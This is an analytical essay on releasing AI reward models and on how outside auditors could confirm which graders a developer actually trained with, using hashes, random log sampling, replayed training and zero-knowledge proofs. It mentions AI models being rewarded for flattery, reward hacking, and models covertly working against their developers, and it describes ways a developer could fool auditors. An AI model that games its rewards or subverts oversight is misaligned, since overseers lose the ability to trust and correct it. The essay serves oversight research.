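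Attackers can already download reward models from NVIDIA, Alibaba and Skywork, or have an open language model grade text, so releasing one more reward model for ordinary chat would add little to this danger. A reward model trained on experts' judgments about dangerous subjects could add more, because it might help someone tell an accurate answer from an inaccurate one. Nobody appears to have documented an attack of this kind, but the possibility is a good reason for developers to check what a reward model was trained on before releasing it.

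The benefits of another release shrink for the same reason. In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported that the research company Goodfire had used the institute's public training data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Publishing another research reward model would therefore add little benefit and little risk, while publishing the reward model behind a widely used assistant would add more of both.

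### Copying by competitors

A developer that publishes a reward model gives its rivals something made from expensive human judgments, and rivals seem to want good graders. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, partly to have Claude grade answers against rubrics and so serve as a reward model for DeepSeek's training. If the accusation is true, companies can already lose some of this value without publishing their reward models.

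A reward model's weights may not suit the model a rival is training, so a developer worried about copying has more reason to protect its comparisons and rubrics. Publishing those would also permanently end their legal protection as trade secrets.

### Exposure of raters and users

Publishing preference data could reveal who made the judgments, even without names. In 2006, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings from roughly 480,000 subscribers, with numbers in place of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings and their dates were enough to pick out a subscriber's record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They identified some subscribers by matching the records with public reviews on IMDb. Netflix cancelled a second contest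 in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from regulators.

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation data likewise identifies each rater by a code. These raters are probably harder to identify than Netflix subscribers, since few people post their opinions of two summaries elsewhere. Users who rate a chatbot's answers are more exposed, because their conversations may contain names, addresses or medical details.

Publishing only the reward model would reveal much less, since it returns a single number. Someone who already had a copy of a private conversation might be able to tell from unusually confident scores that the reward model was trained on it. This is conjecture for commercial reward models.

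### Political pressure

A public reward model would let anyone look up how it scores a politician's name, a religion or a slogan. Officials have already confronted AI companies over how chatbots rate politicians. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism.

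Reward models would supply many more such rankings, but most would mean very little, because changing the punctuation can affect a score more than changing a word. A list of politicians ranked by score would still make an effective headline. An official could also cite such a list as a reason to question a company's contracts under the 2025 executive order on "woke AI".

Twitter's release of its code shows how a company may respond to what readers find. The code contained labels that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, who owned the company. After readers found them, Twitter said it used the labels only to gather statistics, and it quickly deleted them from the public code. Musk said they shouldn't have been there.

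A developer that expected hostile readers might make its reward model look better before publishing it. For example, it could train the public version to give every politician's name the same score, which would avoid bad headlines without changing how its assistant answers questions about politicians.

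## Who should get access, and how could they check that the reward model is the real one?

A developer willing to clean up its reward model before publishing it could also do so before showing it to an auditor. Private access avoids many of the harms of publication, but it gives the public even less chance of noticing a substitution. Any access arrangement therefore needs a way to confirm which reward model the auditor is looking at.

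### From a sealed archive to full release

The easiest way to give outsiders any information about a reward model is to publish its hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one weight in the model produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, or to rebuild a reward model from its hash.

| Option | What outsiders can learn | Whom they must trust | What leaks |
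|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed archive | Nothing until someone opens it | Whoever holds the files | Nothing, barring theft |
| Published hash | Whether a file shown later is the one the developer registered | The developer, to register the grader it really used | That a grader existed on a certain date |
| Auditor queries | Scores for any text the auditor submits | The developer, to connect the right model, and the auditor, to report fairly | Scores, to the auditor |
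| Auditor access to weights | Scores, internal features and the file's hash | The auditor, to report fairly and guard the weights | Everything, if the auditor is careless |
| Researcher interface | Scores, from many independent testers | The developer, to connect the right model | Enough scores to train an imitation |
| Published rubric or audit report | A readable summary | Whoever wrote it | Priorities and known faults, in a form that future models can read |
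| Delayed release | Everything in the weights, but late | The developer, to release the right file | Old weights, and any faults that newer graders share |
| Full release | Everything in the weights | The developer, to release the right file | Everything in the weights |

A sealed archive is more useful if the developer doesn't hold the only copy. The developer could encrypt the files, leave a copy with an escrow company and give the key to a law firm, so that neither could read the reward model alone. A court could then order the two to open the archive even if the developer had deleted its own copy.

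Queries are enough for most tests, but if the auditor's texts pass through the developer's computers, the developer can see which biases the auditor suspects. An auditor who receives only scores also can't compute a hash of the weights, so the scores could come from any model. Someone independent therefore has to handle the weights at least once.

Anyone given access to the reward model becomes another possible source of leaks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for several developers, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026).

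The researcher interface that Lambert proposed in Interconnects would let many more people look for faults, but it could also let rivals copy the reward model. Gao and colleagues trained useful small reward models on a large one's judgments of fewer than 100,000 pairs of answers. A limit of a few thousand queries per researcher would allow many useful tests and slow down copying.

A published rubric is the easiest option to read. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that rubrics distilled from a reward model could serve as an "auditable spec". However, their method produces one rubric per domain, which they acknowledge can be too coarse when the domain covers tasks as different as sales reports and legal documents. A rubric that disagrees with the reward model on about one pair in four could also easily omit an embarrassing preference. A developer that publishes a rubric should let an auditor measure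 how often it agrees with the reward model, with separate results for sensitive topics.

Delaying the release of a reward model makes it less useful to competitors and to models that might game it. The delay should start when the developer last uses the reward model, not when the assistant launches, because the developer may reuse it to train the next assistant. But a release two years later would have been useless to anyone worried about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, since OpenAI withdrew that update within days.

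### What evaluators can see at Anthropic

Some outsiders already have more access than most of these options would give them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six evaluators also have company equipment and a workspace.

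The announcement doesn't appear to mention reward models. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). A reward model is part of a training pipeline, so METR would have good grounds for asking to see one.

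An outside auditor might not be able to publish much of what it found. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic also says it can't publicly share some commercially sensitive information, such as training information.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". A good reward model could also accelerate them, so a report on Anthropic's graders would probably face similar redactions.

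METR at least published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where they have to take its word. The redactions didn't stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. Auditors of a reward model could do the same.

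Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough to be a check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The social ties would matter less if the audit followed a procedure that a second auditor could repeat. Revocable access is harder to fix without a law or a binding contract.

### What evaluators can see at OpenAI

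OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four outside assessors. The table describes their work, based on OpenAI's text as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access that bears on training rewards |
|---|---|---|
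| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training outputs and monitoring records from that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether training encouraged this | Selected checkpoints, training data and records of training interventions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Many transcripts from past training runs |
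| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Not specified |

None of these descriptions appears to mention reward models. METR could still estimate part of the reward by comparing checkpoints from the run. It would learn more if the training outputs come with their scores, but OpenAI's description doesn't specify whether they do.

Apollo Research's assignment is the most relevant here. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists "whether training incentivizes subversion" as the first of four areas that six Apollo staff will examine over four months. Apollo also plans a separate report on training incentives, which would be hard to write without knowing what the graders rewarded.

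Apollo and OpenAI are already arguing about the scope of an independent safety assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had planned, and they are still negotiating. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. A narrow scope would be a serious problem for an audit of rewards, because an assistant may learn from several graders in succession and from other models' answers.

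OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Read literally, that rule covers every reward model the company has never released, though OpenAI presumably had unreleased assistants in mind. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the research teams would still see them.

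Access to staff matters too, because you can't tell from a score whether anyone intended it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an engineer told Apollo that a reward for flattery was deliberate, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

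Other companies have shown some willingness to give outsiders access. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The pilot examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies, not the rewards used to train those agents.

### Showing the auditor a different model

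Access does not guarantee that the auditor sees the reward model the developer used. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic supplied all the non-public evidence, which consisted of internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misled METR, but this kind of review would have trouble catching a company that lied consistently.

Developers sometimes submit a special version of a model for outsiders to judge. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick, labelled experimental, on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and it reached second place. The version people could download ranked about 30 places lower when the site tested it. The site's operators could discover the difference because Meta had released that second version, but an auditor given a private reward model has nothing to compare it with.

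Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017) describe a way round this in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article about decisions that governments and companies make by computer. They propose that an organisation commit to its decision rule before using it, as if sealing the rule in an envelope. It can later reveal the sealed rule to a court, or use a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof to show that a decision followed the rule without revealing it. One of their examples is the US lottery for green cards, whose applicants can't check whether the draw was fair.

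A developer can publish the hash of a large file, such as a reward model, without revealing the file's contents, but a rival may be able to work out the contents of a short file from its hash. Suppose a developer hashes the percentages by which it weights two graders. There are only 101 ways to split 100% into whole numbers, so a rival could hash all of them and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and revealing the number only to the auditor.

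A person who loses the lottery knows it and can demand proof, but nobody outside the company knows what score the reward model gave a particular training answer. An auditor therefore has to pick which scores to check.

### Rescoring a random sample

A check on a training run could go like this:

1. Before using a grader, the developer publishes a hash of its weights, rubric and settings, and of the rule for combining it with other graders. It publishes a new hash after every change.
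2. During training, it logs every scored answer with the prompt, the graders used, each grader's score and the total reward. Each day it publishes a hash of that day's log.
3. After training, the auditor draws entries at random, using a method the developer couldn't have predicted.
4. The developer hands over those entries and proves that they come from the logs it hashed.
5. The auditor confirms that the graders' files match their hashes, scores the answers again, recalculates the total rewards and compares the results with the log.

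The developer can prove that an entry is in the log without revealing the other entries. To do this, it can hash the entries in pairs, then hash those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which it publishes. For a log of a billion entries, each proof takes about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data.

The sample can be small. If a share p of the scores came from an undisclosed grader, and rescoring exposes each one, then

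chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of entries the auditor checks. With p at 1% and n at 300, the chance of missing every one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%, so the auditor catches at least one with 95% probability.

| Share of scores from an undisclosed grader | Entries needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
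| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of the log barely matters, so checking a billion scores takes hardly more work than checking a million. But a secret grader might apply only to a sensitive topic. If it scored every answer about politics, and politics made up 0.1% of the log, a random sample of 300 would miss it about three times out of four. An auditor who sampled politics separately would find it in the first score they checked. But the developer would have to let the auditor search the prompts, which reveals more of the log.

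Rescoring also has to allow for differences that arise even when the model is the real one. For a trained reward model, a narrow tolerance works well, because two separate networks will rarely agree to several decimal places. Language-model graders are harder to check, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one question 1,000 times to a large Qwen model with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the calculation depended on how many requests the server was handling at once. After the company rewrote parts of the software, all 1,000 answers matched.

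Without such a fix, the auditor would have to run the grader several times on each answer and check whether the logged score falls within the usual range. Some of the undisclosed grader's scores would fall within it too. If rescoring exposed only one in five of them, the auditor would need about 1,500 entries to detect a 1% share, instead of 300.

### Running two graders at once

A determined developer could still pass this check with a false log. It could score every answer with two graders, log the clean one's scores, and train on the other's. The hashes would all match, and so would every score the auditor recalculated. Daily hashes prevent the developer from inventing a log after training, but not from keeping a false one during training. Scoring every answer twice would make training more expensive, though probably not by enough to deter anyone.

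To catch this, the auditor has to check that the logged rewards were the ones used to train the assistant. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes that chips in large data centres save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. An auditor could later start from one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training using the developer's records, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. Repeating the training with the logged rewards would expose a false log, because different rewards change the weights differently. But the auditor would need powerful hardware, the exact training software and access to the assistant's weights, which are more valuable than the reward model's.

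A less demanding test may be to check whether the model changed in the direction the logged scores would predict. Suppose the log gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1 for the same prompt. Training on those scores should generally raise the odds of A relative to B, and the auditor can compare the odds in the checkpoints before and after. One pair proves little, because training on other prompts also moves the odds, but if the odds moved the wrong way for thousands of pairs, the developer would need to explain why. Nobody appears to have tried this on a full training run, and it would probably miss a secret grader that agreed with the clean one on most questions.

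A related technique checks a developer's records of its training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to the data it has just trained on. A verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the text that the developer's records place just before it. This could help confirm that an answer was in the training data, but not what reward it earned.

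Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle cover the rewards as well. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues had a developer prove that hashed weights came from training on hashed data. The developer then answered an auditor's questions with further proofs, without showing the auditor the weights or the data. They demonstrated the method on image classifiers and recommendation systems, which are much smaller than a modern assistant.

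None of these methods can detect a training stage that the developer omits from its records. A developer could train a specialist model with a secret grader, have it write a few hundred thousand answers, and teach the assistant to imitate them. The assistant's reinforcement learning log would still be complete and accurate. An auditor would need to trace where the imitation data came from, much as OpenAI had to when mentions of goblins turned up in its example answers. Employees who know about the extra stage may be the best safeguard, which is another reason to let auditors talk to them.

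### Would audits make developers keep less?

A company that expects outsiders to read its records may keep fewer of them. For years, Google set many staff chats to delete after 24 hours unless an employee saved them. In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. An AI developer could likewise delete each reward model as soon as training ended, and this would currently be legal in most cases.

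Developers need to keep graders for a while anyway to investigate faults. Published hashes would also make later deletion obvious. If a developer has registered 12 graders and can produce only 9, the auditor knows that 3 are missing and roughly when the developer used them. Hashes can't restore the missing files, so a sensible rule would treat a missing file as a failed audit. Otherwise, a developer would be better off deleting an incriminating grader than handing it over.

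Outside access is a greater threat to candid notes than to files of weights. The testers who felt that something was off about GPT-4o might have kept quiet if they had expected a regulator to read their comments. The US aviation regulator faces a similar problem and generally waives penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days. An audit scheme could be more lenient about faults that the developer recorded and fixed than about faults that the auditor had to discover.

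Developers might also write graders for show. If an audit leads a company to remove a bias from the grader it actually trains with, the audit has worked, whatever the company's motives. Graders for show do harm when the presentable part has little influence on the reward. The grader might count for only 2% of the total, or its rubric might include a paragraph on honesty that barely affects the judge model's scores. The registered weight of each grader would expose the first problem if the graders' scores have a similar spread. To detect the second, an auditor can delete the paragraph and score the same answers again. If hardly any scores change, the paragraph was probably included to satisfy auditors.
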